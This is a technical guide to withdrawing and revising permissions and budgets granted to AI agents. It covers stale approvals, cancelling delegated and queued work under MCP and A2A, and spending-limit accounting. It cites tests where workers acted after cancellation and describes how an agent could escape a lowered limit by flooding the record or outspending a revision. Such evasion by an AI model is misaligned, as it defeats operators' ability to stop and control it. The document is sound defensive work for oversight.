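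When the service also checked the approval, it refused all 12. The agents then published to *staging*, a separate trial version, in 11 cases and stopped in the other. They had separate approval for staging and instructions to use it if they lost approval for production. The test therefore shows that these models can follow a fallback plan, but not what they would do without one. None of the agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, although their instructions included a command for it. Gemma and Qwen rarely got as far as publishing, even when nobody withdrew approval.

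This suggests that operators should include a permitted alternative in an agent's instructions and grant permission for it separately. They can also avoid withdrawing more than they need to. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes that when a user changes part of an instruction, the system should cancel only the approvals that the change affects and request only those that are missing. If a user has approved sending a report to two colleagues and then drops one of them, the agent wouldn't need new approval to send it to the other.

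### Approvals that go out of date without a withdrawal

An approval can become outdated even if nobody withdraws it. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) call this a *stale approval* and give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. One agent asks a manager to approve a transfer of 1 credit. While she considers it, another agent spends the last credit. If she then says yes and the system relies on its earlier budget check, the team spends 11. To prevent this, the system can reserve the credit while she decides or check the budget again after she answers. If it checks again, it may have to refuse a transfer she has just approved.

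*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, November 2026) studies a similar problem with files. It starts from the principle that a decision recorded in one component isn't necessarily still valid when another component acts on it, so the second component has to check.

One design ties each grant for an approved action to a version of the agent's permission, the exact operation and its content, and the current revision of the target file. The system can carry out the action only if, at that moment, nobody has withdrawn that version of the permission and the file is still at the revision the approver saw.

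The approval software they tested already enforced the condition on withdrawals but not the one on revisions. In a live test, one session requested approval to write to a file, and another session then changed the file. When the approval came through, the software checked who was asking, which file and operation the grant covered, and the version of the permission. These were all in order, so it overwrote the newer file with the first session's text. In the ticket example, the supervisor withdraws her approval while the ticket stays at version 7, whereas here the approval still stood but the file had changed. An operator needs to check both the approval and its target, because a system can pass every test of one check and fail every test of the other.

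Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 controlled cases with and without the revision check. Without it, the software overwrote newer work in all 160 cases where the file had changed. The check blocked all 160 of those writes and still let through the 140 actions whose approvals were current. There is much less evidence from live runs, only one of which got as far as overwriting a newer file. Like Santos-Grueiro, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the check protects the file only if the check and the write are one atomic step.

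Permission versions make it simpler to withdraw approval when an agent has many actions waiting. If 40 approved changes are queued under version 5 of the agent's permission, the operator can withdraw version 5 instead of finding and cancelling each change, and the software will refuse each one when its turn comes. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which grant version authorised each operation, which would allow the same check.

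Tying an approval to a file's or ticket's whole revision can also block harmless actions. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the service refused some writes because someone had changed an unrelated part of the ticket. All five models also caused refusals themselves by sending two approved changes to the same ticket at once. The first change raised the ticket's version, which invalidated the approval for the second. An operator can reduce these refusals by tying each approval only to the facts it depends on, but must know which facts those are.

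## How can an operator tell that delegated and queued work has lost its authority?

An operator can be sure that delegated and queued work has lost its authority only when every service that could act on that work rejects the withdrawn grant, and someone has accounted for the messages still in transit between those services. Stopping the agent is much weaker evidence, because the services may still act on work it has already handed off.

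Suppose the purchasing agent is restocking a company's printers. It has reserved 20 ink cartridges with a supplier, queued a job to confirm the reservation at 2 a.m., and asked a courier company's agent to arrange a van. At 5 p.m. the manager withdraws the grant. She successfully cancels the van, revokes the agent's token and stops its process, but the queued job still runs at 2 a.m. and buys the ink.

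| What the manager sees | What it shows | What could still commit |
|---|---|---|
| The courier's agent replies that it has cancelled the task | The task's status has changed | A van booking that the agent had already passed to a driver |
| The issuer confirms that it has revoked the token | The issuer no longer honours that token | The 2 a.m. job, which runs under the queue worker's own login |
| The agent's process has stopped | One program is no longer running | The job, the reservation and the van, which are all on other computers |

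The example is adapted from Zhu and Wang, who point out that even all three signals together don't prove that the work has stopped.

### What cancelling a task promises

Two open protocols cover much of this hand-over of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both treat cancellation as a request.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a draft of the rules, makes support for cancellation optional. Either side can send a one-way notice with the ID of the request to be stopped and an optional reason. For longer jobs, the protocol's *Tasks* lets a server answer a tool call with a handle, which the agent's software can use to check on the task or cancel it. The task feature was experimental in the November 2025 version. The protocol's *2663 tasks extension* moved it out of the core protocol to let it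 develop faster, so its rules may change again.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also removed sessions, so an operator can't end leftover work by closing one. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the agent's software sends back with later calls. The operator needs a record of these handles to find the leftover work.

A2A's current version calls the operation `CancelTask`. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a caller whose request is supported "should expect no more task updates". This covers only messages, so the van booking could still go through later and the caller may not hear about it. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists clearer rules on when a caller may cancel, but permission to cancel is not evidence that the work has stopped. The caller also can't expect to check the other agent's internal state,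 because Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2025) was designed to let agents cooperate without that access.

Zhu and Wang think this caution is right because remote work may already be impossible to stop. Local controls don't prove that work has stopped either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found in July that the stop functions of six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent later effects.

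### Retiring a grant step by step

Zhu and Wang call their alternative *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original grant, from which the agent's credentials, jobs and delegated tasks get their authority. They use "quiescence" to mean only that the withdrawn grant can't authorise anything new, whereas it normally means that all activity has stopped. Work under other grants can therefore continue.

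Suppose the purchasing grant is at version 5:

1. The company's central record retires version 5. In the same atomic step, it freezes a list of the services and enforcement points that work under version 5 could reach, and of the messages already sent under it.
2. The record refuses to issue credentials, delegate tasks or widen permissions under version 5 from then on.
3. Each enforcement point sets up a barrier and refuses any later action that relies on version 5. It also writes a receipt for each outstanding action that it accepted before the barrier.
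4. Each service reports the unfinished work it holds, and a coordinator matches every message that one service sent with what became of it at the other end.
5. A separate program checks the reports and answers yes, no or undetermined.

If the record retires version 5 at 5:00:00 and the supplier's barrier takes effect at 5:00:04, a confirmation that the supplier accepted at 5:00:02 remains valid. The 2 a.m. job fails. The manager can see from the receipts what the agent bought during the revision window, which she needs to work out the spent total.

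Confirming that delegated or queued work has lost its authority doesn't undo what the work has already done. An ink order that the supplier accepted at 5:00:02 may still arrive on Thursday, and the courier may still be owed a fee.

The frozen list is probably the weakest part. Zhu and Wang prove that the checker never wrongly returns yes, but the proof assumes that the list covers every route by which the agent's work could take effect. If the agent had also set up a weekly order with a shop missing from the list, the checker could return yes while the orders kept coming.

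### A message between two empty queues

Checking each service for work left under version 5 can miss a job that is in transit between services. Suppose the company's queue sends the ink job to the supplier at 5:01:00 and correctly reports at 5:01:01 that it is empty. The supplier also correctly reports an empty queue at 5:01:02, and the job arrives at 5:01:03.

Counting messages can miss a job that is still in transit. Suppose the company sends the supplier one job for ink and one for paper, and the network delivers the paper job twice while the ink job is delayed. Two messages were sent and two received, so the counts match even though the ink job hasn't arrived.

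Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier. The coordinator looks for exactly one outcome for each: the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire under an enforced deadline. If the recipient accepted it, the resulting job must appear in the recipient's own report. Because nobody can create new messages under version 5 after the first step, the list can't grow while the coordinator works through it.

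Computer scientists have long faced a similar problem in deciding when a calculation spread across many machines has finished, and Zhu and Wang borrow from their methods. But whether a machine is active is a poor guide to whether it still has authority, because an idle machine may have a job scheduled for 2 a.m. and a busy one may be working entirely under somebody else's grant.

Work can also be missing from every queue because a program has already picked it up. Santos-Grueiro (2026) showed this in *When Does Authorization End?* using NATS, a system for passing messages between programs. After someone cleared the queue, NATS reported nothing stored or waiting, but in all 30 runs a program that had already received a message still acted on it. When the test software waited for such programs to finish before reporting success, none of 30 runs produced a late effect.

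Kafka, which stores and passes on streams of data, had a similar gap. In all 10 test runs, it wrote a request that had passed its permission check earlier, even though every server had since applied the revocation. Santos-Grueiro added a gate that blocks new uses of the withdrawn permission and delays confirming the revocation until earlier requests have finished. With the gate, there were no late writes, and unrelated requests were not held up. In both experiments the tester deliberately paused the work at the worst moment, so the results show that late effects are possible but not how common they are.

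Zhu and Wang count an action as accepted once it can go ahead without another permission check, so a receipt could cover the Kafka request before the write happens. Santos-Grueiro's gate waits for the write, which is safer if the operator is about to rely on the result, for example by telling a colleague that a record is final.

### When a worker has a second grant

Suppose the courier's agent works for two departments. Purchasing has asked it to collect ink, and the returns department has separately authorised it to collect parcels from customers. The manager withdraws only the authority that purchasing gave it.

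Shutting down the courier's agent would stop the returns collections, which are still authorised. Leaving it running might let it collect the ink under the authority of the returns department, which never asked for any.

Zhu and Wang propose recording, for each piece of work, which grants would be enough to authorise it and which one it is using. The ink collection uses purchasing's grant, so it has to stop unless it can switch to another. The switch must be atomic, and the other grant must be current and authorise exactly the work that remains. The returns grant covers parcels from customers, not ink from a supplier, so the ink collection ends while the agent carries on with its returns.

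Some work needs two grants. If the company requires both finance and IT to authorise a laptop purchase, withdrawing either grant stops it. A record that lists only "finance, IT" doesn't show whether the agent needed both grants or only one of them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study a narrower question: when an operator withdraws one delegation, which agents lose their authority? They draw the delegations as a network that starts from the original grants. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it. If reach(G) is the set of agents that such paths reach in network G, then withdrawing a set of delegations R removes authority from

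reach(G) − reach(G without R).

In the courier example, the path through the returns department survives, so the agent isn't in that set.

Liu and colleagues compare this rule with two shortcuts. The first cuts off the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it, which would stop the returns collections. The second does the same only within the operator's own organisation, so it misses agents in other organisations whose only authority came through the withdrawn delegation.

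The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority on workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent software. Cutting off every agent below the point of withdrawal gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and cutting off only those within the same organisation did so in 49.0%. The second method failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority. VERA was right every time because its rule defines the right answer. The failure rates of the two simpler methods depend on the workflows, which the researchers designed, so they can't be used to estimate how often real companies would have these problems.

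An operator can also make a mistake when withdrawing several delegations at once. Suppose someone hacks the courier's agent, and both departments withdraw their delegations. Software that handles the two withdrawals separately finds each time that the other department still authorises the agent, so it leaves the agent's authority in place. In randomly generated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of the batches tested. The software can avoid it by removing all the withdrawn delegations before checking for surviving paths.

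VERA doesn't notify anyone of a withdrawal or track jobs that an agent has already sent. It could correctly show that the courier's agent has lost its authority to collect ink while a booking made an hour ago still goes through. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for the delay before a withdrawal takes effect by multiplying the agent's rate of work by the time its old permission can remain in use, much as for cached access tokens. VERA's calculation adds little to that delay. In a network of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second.

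### What the tests of root-scoped quiescence show

Zhu and Wang built a working version of their method and ran 17 test cases, which all ended as they had specified in advance. In the most useful comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. In every case, the worker acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | What happened to the late action |
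|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in both cases |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant in the central record | Accepted in the one case |
| Did both and set up a barrier at the enforcement point | Refused in both cases |

The barrier caused the difference. It also worked after a restart and against a second program that had loaded its copy of the record before the withdrawal.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records of the test runs in 44 ways that broke the rules, for example by changing the order so that a message was sent after the withdrawal. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that the tampering wouldn't cause a mismatch, but the checker still rejected all 44.

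The tests involved no live providers and made no network requests, and an accepted "effect" was an entry in a local file. Some of the simulated services stood for MCP or A2A endpoints but didn't run the real software. The tests are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show that a supplier or courier would install the barriers and produce the reports, or that the answer would arrive soon enough to be useful. Santos-Grueiro's experiments used real NATS and Kafka software, but each covered a single system, not work passing between several companies.

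### Providers that offer no way to query or block

Suppose the ink supplier has no way to look up a reservation, refuse version 5 or confirm that an order can no longer go through. It could then send the company exactly the same replies whether or not the order could still go through, so no program could tell which was true from those replies alone.

When the supplier's evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang's checker returns "undetermined", unless it has proof that another job is still live, in which case it returns "no". Neither elapsed time nor the agent's report that it has stopped can change "undetermined" to "yes". The supplier may never provide the evidence, so the operator may never get a "yes".

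An operator can use an enforced expiry to establish that a queued purchase can no longer go through. If a supplier reliably drops unconfirmed ink reservations at midnight, a job scheduled to confirm one at 2 a.m. will have nothing left to confirm. Without an expiry, the operator should count the price of the ink as spent, as with any payment whose outcome is unknown.

She has better options before the agent starts work. The company could keep the supplier's login in its own gateway and send every confirmation through it. The gateway could then refuse the 2 a.m. job even though the supplier can't. This doesn't help if the supplier automatically turns reservations into orders, so the agent shouldn't make such reservations unless the company is willing to pay for the orders.

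Sometimes the provider has the necessary control but the agent's tool omits it. Santos-Grueiro checked whether one safety-relevant control in each of 20 operations carried over from the provider's own interface to the tool an agent would use. The tools kept 11 of the controls intact, dropped two, weakened two and moved five to a different point in the process. For instance, GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since a reviewer approved it, but the MCP tool in the test had no equivalent. An operator who cannot block an action through the agent's tool should check whether the provider offers a way to block it directly.

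### Lowering a limit along a chain of delegations

When an operator withdraws a grant completely, each enforcement point only needs notice that version 5 is no longer valid. Reducing a grant is harder because each enforcement point also needs the remaining amount, which depends on what the others have allowed.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes some of the rules this would need. A helper's ceiling can't be higher than that of the agent that delegated to it, and the helper starts with the spending already on that agent's record, so authority can't grow as it passes down the chain. But Muruaga sets the ceilings when a session begins. If an operator later lowers the purchasing agent's ceiling from $100 to $50 and a helper still has the old $100 ceiling, the helper's ceiling is higher than that of the agent it works for.

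Lowering every ceiling to $50 isn't enough either. Muruaga's proof covers only a single chain, and the purchasing agent may have two helpers. If the agent has spent $30, each helper's count starts at $30 and each can spend another $20, for a total of $70. The enforcement points need to share one total or divide the remaining $20 between the helpers.

When a budget is divided among agents, each agent has to wait for the agents below it to confirm their cuts before confirming its own. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $30 and given each of two helpers $35, and the first helper has passed $20 of its share to a helper of its own. Nobody else has spent anything when the manager lowers the total to $50. That leaves $20, or $10 for each branch. The first helper can't truthfully confirm a $10 limit until its own helper has given up at least $10. Until then, total spending could reach $60 even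 if the first helper spends nothing and the second stays within its $10 limit.

Delays can also add up when each agent passes the instruction to the next. If every step takes up to five seconds, a cut can take up to 20 seconds to pass through four delegations, and the confirmation can take another 20 to return. A central service avoids this by contacting every enforcement point directly, but only if it has a complete list of them.

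An operator who narrows permissions must also determine which of a helper's rights fit within the new grant. When rights are plain lists of actions and resources, software can keep whatever appears on both lists, as Muruaga's software does at each delegation. Many permissions are harder to compare. For example, "orders under $50" and "orders from approved suppliers" overlap, but neither contains the other. Ibrahim and Li (2026) accept in *Overlaying Governance* that rules for ranking permissions from wider to narrower are specific to each field. Where no such rule exists, the operator has to withdraw the helper's permission and write a new one.

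The company also has to decide what happens to unfinished jobs. It could retire version 5, issue a smaller version 6, and let each job switch only if version 6 covers exactly the work that remains. Zhu and Wang's definition seems to allow this, since the replacement authority can come from the same source as long as it doesn't depend on the retired version. But their records include whether a grant is sufficient, not how much money it has left, so two $15 jobs could each be approved against the same remaining $20. To prevent this, the switch would also have to reserve each job's cost in the same atomic step.

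None of Zhu and Wang's 17 cases lowers a limit, and VERA's replays only withdraw delegations. Until someone tests lowering a limit along a delegation chain, the cautious method is to withdraw the grant completely, wait for confirmation that the old work has lost its authority, and then issue a new grant for what is left. The agent and its helpers are idle during the wait. If the agent had spent $30 and the receipts show another $12, a total limit of $50 leaves $8 for the new grant. If one supplier's answer stays undetermined, the manager can subtract the most that supplier could still charge and let the rest of the work resume.

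## Which fixes carry over from token allowances to other systems?

Cumulative accounting carries over best, because it doesn't depend on a blockchain. It needs a single record of the limit and the total spent, and a service that checks and updates that record atomically. A token contract can provide both by itself, but a company that pays for its agents' work through cards, model gateways and cloud accounts has to build them. The other fixes carry over with changes. Setting the allowance to zero first works better in ordinary systems than on Ethereum, and adding to or subtracting from the allowance works worse.

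### What changes outside a blockchain

| | Token contract | Ordinary payment or permission service |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Every computer on the network applies the same transactions in the same order | Servers may disagree unless they share a database |
| Updates | Each transaction finishes completely or changes nothing | Atomic only if the developers make them so |
| Record | The contract stores the allowance and moves the tokens | The limit, the spent total and the money are often in different systems |
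| Waiting revisions | Usually public | Private, and the service can handle them before payments |
| Stopping the spender | Only if the contract has a pause function | The service can lock the record or pause the agent |
| After a payment | Final | The company can cancel or recover some payments |

The most important difference is that a token contract checks its record of the allowance and moves the tokens in the same step, so no one can change the allowance between the check and the transfer. A model gateway checks its own record, then sends the request to another company and may never receive a response.

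Private queues prevent the deliberate attack, since an agent that can't see a revision coming can't rush to spend before it. But an agent that happens to spend while a revision is waiting can produce the same sequence of events, so the worst case is just as bad, though less likely. The service can also shorten the wait by handling revisions before payments. If 200 payments are waiting and the service processes ten a second, moving a revision from the back of the queue to the front cuts its wait from 20 seconds to almost nothing.

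Refunds can reduce the damage from an overrun, but operators shouldn't rely on them to keep an agent within its limit. As Zhou and Zhang point out, no later action can undo a disclosure to an outsider. Refunds can also cause an overrun if the service subtracts them from the spent total before the money arrives. An agent with a $50 limit could return a $50 purchase and then spend another $50. If the seller rejects the return, the company has paid $100.

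### Comparing versions instead of balances

The usual counterpart of compare-and-set is a web request with an `If-Match` condition, like the one that protected the support ticket. The program sends back the record's label (its *entity tag*, or ETag), and the server rejects the request with error code 412 if the label is out of date. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe this as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work. Databases can do the same by storing a version number in each row and accepting a write only if that number hasn't changed.

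Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes an ETag that a program can send when it updates a budget, and warns that an update with an empty ETag overwrites other changes. For Azure budgets, Microsoft's *Budgets* calls the ETag optional, but its *az consumption budget*, a page about command-line tools, says that one command requires the latest ETag for every update. Operators should include the latest ETag even where it is optional.

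Google describes its budgets as plans that can trigger alerts, and doesn't say that they block spending. These budgets show that conditional updates are practical for spending figures, but they are weaker evidence that such updates are practical for limits that stop an agent. Notion's credit limits do cap what an agent uses, but programs can't update them conditionally.

`If-Match` requires an ETag that changes whenever the visible contents of the record change. If the record shows the spent total next to the limit, every payment produces a new ETag, and a request to lower the limit fails if it carries the old one. A busy agent can therefore block a reduction of its own limit, as it can with a token's remaining allowance.

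Suppose payments arrive at random at a rate of r, and other administrators revise the grant at a rate of a. Let t be the time between the operator reading the record and the server making the comparison. Her revision succeeds with probability

e^(−(r + a)t) if the label covers the whole record, or

e^(−at) if it covers only the terms of the grant.

If she has the settings page open for 30 seconds, the chance that the agent makes no payments in that time is about 5% at a rate of six a minute. The chance that her colleagues make no revisions is over 99.9% at a rate of two a day.

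The service should therefore compare a version number that rises with each revision and stays the same when the agent spends. It could also keep the terms and the spending in separate records, each with its own ETag. Jurkovikj (2026), in *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, proposes a more general method, a second label that covers only the information that matters to the change. This is an individual's draft and not a standard, but several of its rules are useful for any versioned grant:

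- The label must change whenever something changes that could make the planned action unsafe. The service can leave payments out if the limit is a lifetime total, because spending $40 doesn't alter what "$400 in total" permits. If it stores only a remaining allowance, leaving payments out brings back the N + M overrun.
- Every program that can change the grant must take part in the same atomic comparison, including administrators' tools and background jobs. A job that renews monthly budgets is easy to forget.
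- A label should not repeat if earlier changes matter. A rising version number meets this rule and so avoids the ABA problem, but a label calculated from the limit alone doesn't.
- After a refusal, a program shouldn't just resend the request with the new label. Suppose the manager's cut from $1,000 to $400 fails because a colleague has just set the limit to $300. Resending it would raise the limit.

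A server may also ignore `If-Match` and apply the change anyway. Replying to a developer on the HTTP working group's mailing list, Thomson (2025) seemed to confirm that the rule binds only servers that choose to support the header. The operator can test a service by sending a wrong ETag with a harmless change, such as a new display name. Setting the limit to its current value is a poor test, because Fielding and Reschke allow a server to report success if the record already has the requested value.

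In an emergency, the operator may not want her change to depend on a condition that could block it. A service could offer a command that lowers the limit to $400 if the stored limit is higher and otherwise leaves it alone. Neither the agent's payments nor a colleague's edit could cause the command to leave the limit above $400, and sending it twice would do no harm unless someone had raised the limit in between. Google Cloud's list of budget commands includes no similar command.

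### Adding and subtracting safely

On Ethereum, a signed transaction can take effect only once, so resubmitting one that seems lost does no harm. Ordinary requests don't have this protection unless someone builds it. The AWS guide *Implement resource counters with Amazon DynamoDB* explains that when an update ends in a server error, the program can't always tell whether the database made the change. Amazon's client software retries by default. If the manager adds $100 to a $400 limit and the first reply gets lost, the retry can raise the limit to $600 instead of $500. Subtracting twice is less dangerous, because the agent ends up with too little.

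Comparing labels resolves some of these cases. After an error, the program can read the record again. The update didn't happen if the label is unchanged, and it did if the label is the one the program tried to write. But if someone else has changed the label, this check doesn't show whether the update happened. AWS's example uses random labels, which also keep a program from mistaking another program's update for its own, as could happen if both tried to write "version 8".

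The more reliable fix is to give each revision an identifier that stays the same across retries, as payment systems do. DynamoDB skips an update if it has already applied one with the same identifier, but it keeps identifiers for only ten minutes. This protection doubles the cost of a simple update. A program that might retry after an hour can store the identifier permanently in the same atomic step as the change, which costs about four times as much as a simple update.

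The program has to save the identifier before it sends the request. If it crashes and then retries with a new identifier, the database treats the retry as a second raise. The same happens if the manager sees no reply and clicks "add $100" again, unless the website recognises the second click as a retry.

Stating the new total is simpler because setting a limit to $500 twice has the same effect as setting it once. A delayed copy of the request could still undo a later revision, but a version condition prevents that.

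### Pause, settle and reopen

An operator who sets a token allowance to zero may be unable to tell whether the agent spent it first. An ordinary service can record which agent made each payment. The operator can pause the grant, settle its unfinished work, and reopen it with a new limit that includes what the agent has already spent.

To settle the work, the service has to find out what happened to every hold, unanswered request and amount given to another agent. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, *Agent libOS* charges the full reserved amount, as with lost replies. It also keeps unresolved reservations on record so that recovery software can deal with them later.

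A service that checks whether a request fits within the limit but reserves nothing has no list of unfinished requests to settle. The operator would have to get them from the companies that received them.

The pause must reach every enforcement point, and the operator must not reopen the grant too early. If she reopens it while a $200 payment is missing from the spent total, the agent can spend $200 too much. An unanswered request can keep the grant paused indefinitely unless she counts it at its maximum cost. Circle's reset resembles a pause, but it leaves the wallet with a default limit instead of a limit of zero.

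A database lock is a much shorter pause. AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB* recommends version comparisons when conflicts are rare and describes locking as the approach when they are likely. A lock stops other programs from changing the record, but it can't stop a payment that has already been sent.

An operator can lower a limit without pausing the agent if the system records cumulative spending. A pause is worth the interruption when the system stores only the remaining allowance, when several systems each record part of the spending, or when the agent is moving to a new key or permission that would reset its spending count to zero.

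### Cumulative accounting outside a token contract

A company that controls its own payment service avoids the biggest drawback of cumulative accounting in tokens, because it can update its applications to treat a limit as a lifetime total. It can also give the manager a "$30 more" button that adds the earlier spending automatically, as long as the service stores the result as a fixed total and ignores duplicate requests.

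The harder requirement is to keep a single record of spending, or to divide it correctly among the company's servers. A card issuer and a model gateway can't enforce a combined limit if they keep separate totals.

Payments and revisions also need different kinds of update. If every payment has to read the record, compare its label and write a new total, simultaneous payments keep making each other fail. AWS warns that the retries can then create an ever-growing backlog. A single instruction such as "add $8 if the total stays within the limit" avoids this because the database applies these instructions one at a time.

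This instruction must use the current limit. In AWS's examples, the program sends the threshold with the update. If the program calculated that threshold from a $100 limit and the operator has since lowered the limit to $50, the database can accept a payment it should refuse. The program can prevent this by also requiring that the grant's version hasn't changed. A payment can then fail because the operator revised the grant, which should be rare, but payments can't cause revisions to fail.

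AWS also describes a ledger, in which each change is a separate entry with its own identifier. The program can safely retry an entry, but it has to add up all the entries to get the total. For that reason, AWS says a ledger can't reliably enforce a threshold. It is more useful for checking or rebuilding the total spent.

### Nonces and expiry dates

Signed permits are numbered to keep them in order, and other systems can number revisions to an agent's grant in the same way. Each enforcement point stores the highest revision number it has received and ignores anything lower, so a mistaken increase that arrives after its correction can't replace it. This fails if two administrators' tools assign numbers independently, or if a server restarts from an old backup and accepts revisions it had already replaced. After a restart, the server should get the current grant before it approves anything.

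Expiry dates limit how long an agent can use a forgotten or unreachable grant. On a blockchain, every computer uses the time recorded in the block, whereas ordinary servers have their own clocks. If a server's clock is two minutes behind, the server accepts an expired grant for two extra minutes.

A renewal should extend the date and keep the spent total, unless the operator intends a new budget for each period.

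### Why money needs more than the right order

When an agent's permissions are a set of rights, withdrawing the old rights before granting new ones is enough. An operator who switches an agent from making payments to exporting customer data must wait until the payment service rejects the agent's old token before allowing exports. She doesn't need to know how many payments the agent made before deciding what it may do next.

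A grant that replaces an agent's budget should allow only the new total limit minus what the agent has already spent. If a payment is missing from the spent total, the agent can spend that amount again.

Some permissions need a count of their uses too. If the operator replaces an approval to issue one refund with another, the agent may issue two refunds. Before she gives the second approval, she has to find out whether the agent has used the first.

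### Lowering a $1,000 limit to $400

Suppose the purchasing agent has a $1,000 limit. It has spent $250, the payment service is holding $200 for a printer, and the agent has assigned $150 to a helper. That leaves $1,000 − $250 − $200 − $150 = $400. The manager then lowers the total limit from $1,000 to $400.

If the system stores only the remaining allowance, her revision replaces $400 with $400. If the revision arrives before the agent spends more, nothing changes, and the total can still reach $1,000. Compare-and-set wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the stored value is what she expected. In the worst case, the agent spends the remaining $400 just before the revision arrives, and the revision then gives it another $400. Including the hold and the helper's share, the exposure is $1,400.

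With cumulative accounting, the exposure is $1,000 before the change takes effect, because the old limit still applies. If the agent spends nothing more in that time, the record then shows $600 spent or promised against a limit of $400. The service refuses new spending, but the total can still reach $600 if the company honours the hold and lets the helper keep its share. That passes the second test of a safe revision but fails the first, so the manager has to decide what to do with the hold and the share:

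| What the manager does | Spent or promised | Available for new spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaves both in place | $600 | $0 |
| Recalls the helper's $150 | $450 | $0 |
| Cancels the $200 hold | $400 | $0 |
| Does both | $250 | $150 |

Cancelling the hold alone brings the total within the new limit, so the helper can finish its work if that matters more than the printer. If she also recalls the helper's share, the main agent can spend the $150 instead.

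The helper may have spent part of its share by the time she recalls it. If it has spent $60, it can return only $90. Total spending is then $310, which leaves $90 after she cancels the hold. As with regional shares, the service should wait for confirmation before making the $90 available again.

The $200 payment may also have gone out already. If so, the total is at least $450, and the agent can't spend anything more under the new limit. Recalling the helper's money is still worthwhile because it keeps the total from reaching $600. If nobody knows whether the payment went out, the manager should assume it did until she finds out.

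Software that moves money between agents needs its own checks. An early version of *Concordat* let a program increase an agent's allowance by transferring a negative amount to a helper. The next version fixed this. Concordat also prevents an agent with a limited budget from creating a helper with an unlimited one.

Agent libOS charges each use to the helper and to every agent above it. If the payment system worked this way, the manager wouldn't need to recall a share. With $250 spent and $200 on hold, a limit of $400 would stop both agents immediately. Cancelling the hold would leave $150 for either agent to spend.

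Separate shares can also leave money that no agent can use. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, includes an experiment with three helpers that each needed to reserve 31 units for a model call. An equal split of 60 units would have given each helper 20, too little to start. With 33 units each, all three completed their calls and spent 69 in total. A shared budget of 60 with reservations could have allowed one call at a time, returning the unused part of each reservation before the next call.

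The manager should also check that she means $400 in total. If she means $400 more than the $250 already spent, the new limit is $650. If she means $400 more after the hold and the helper's share, the limit is $1,000, and she doesn't need to change anything.

### Procedure for revising a grant

To lower a limit:

1. Set the new total on the condition that the grant's version hasn't changed. In an emergency, use an "at most" command if the service has one, or pause the grant.
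2. Make sure that every enforcement point refuses new spending, reservations and delegations that would exceed the new limit.
3. Cancel holds for payments that haven't gone out, if the operator doesn't want to honour them, and recall unspent money from helpers.
4. Count every request with an unknown outcome at its maximum cost.
5. Let the agent continue if the new limit is higher than everything spent or promised.

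To raise a limit, the operator should first finish any cut still under way, then set the new total on the same version condition. If the service only lets her add an amount, she should use a request identifier. When the agent has helpers, she should raise its limit before theirs, or they may spend money that the agent's budget doesn't yet include. If the version condition fails, she should find out what changed before trying again, since a colleague may have lowered the limit for a good reason.

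Sometimes a service can't edit a grant, as with signed mandates and many keys. To replace one:

1. Withdraw the old grant and prevent anyone from renewing it.
2. Wait until every enforcement point refuses it or it has expired everywhere.
3. For a budget, settle the unfinished work and calculate the spent total.
4. Issue the new grant. A service that carries over the spent total needs the new total limit, while one that starts counting from zero needs that limit minus what the agent has spent or promised.

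A set of rights doesn't need the third step unless the agent can use some of them only a fixed number of times.

### When the enforcement point can't reach the record

During an outage, an enforcement point may be unable to check whether the operator has lowered a limit or how much the agent has spent elsewhere. It can refuse the agent's actions or rely on the last information it received.

Jurkovikj's draft requires a server that supports the new condition to refuse a change when it can't evaluate that condition. Santos-Grueiro similarly treats missing evidence as a reason to abort an action. Refusing in these cases protects the operator's limits, but an outage at the approval service can stop authorised work, and reservations may expire before the agent can use them.

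Allowing actions during an outage keeps the agent working, but any revision the operator makes in that time may not take effect. If an agent spends $8 a minute and the enforcement point can't reach the record for half an hour, the agent can spend up to $240 after the manager has told the service to stop it. With several servers the total can be higher, because each may allow the full amount that was left when it last read the record.

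The company can limit that risk by giving each server a small offline allowance in advance, like the regional shares of a divided budget. If each of four servers gets $10, the agent can keep making small purchases until every server has used its $10. If the company cuts the agent's spending limit during the outage, it can't recover any of the $40 until the servers report back.

The right choice also depends on the action. A company may reasonably let an agent read a public calendar for a few minutes under an old permission, but it has much more to lose from payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The enforcement point should therefore refuse those beyond any offline allowance. It should also refuse them if the agent could cause the outage itself, for example by flooding the record with requests, because the agent could otherwise escape a lower limit.

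An operator who can't reach the record needs another way to stop the agent, such as freezing its card with the issuer or revoking its key with the provider. She should set this up in advance and check that it doesn't depend on the database that holds the record.

When the connection returns, each server should first get the current version of the grant and report what it allowed during the outage. The company can then settle the total spent before it refills any offline allowance. A ledger like the one AWS describes works well for these reports, because a server that gets no reply can resend the same entry without counting the spending twice.
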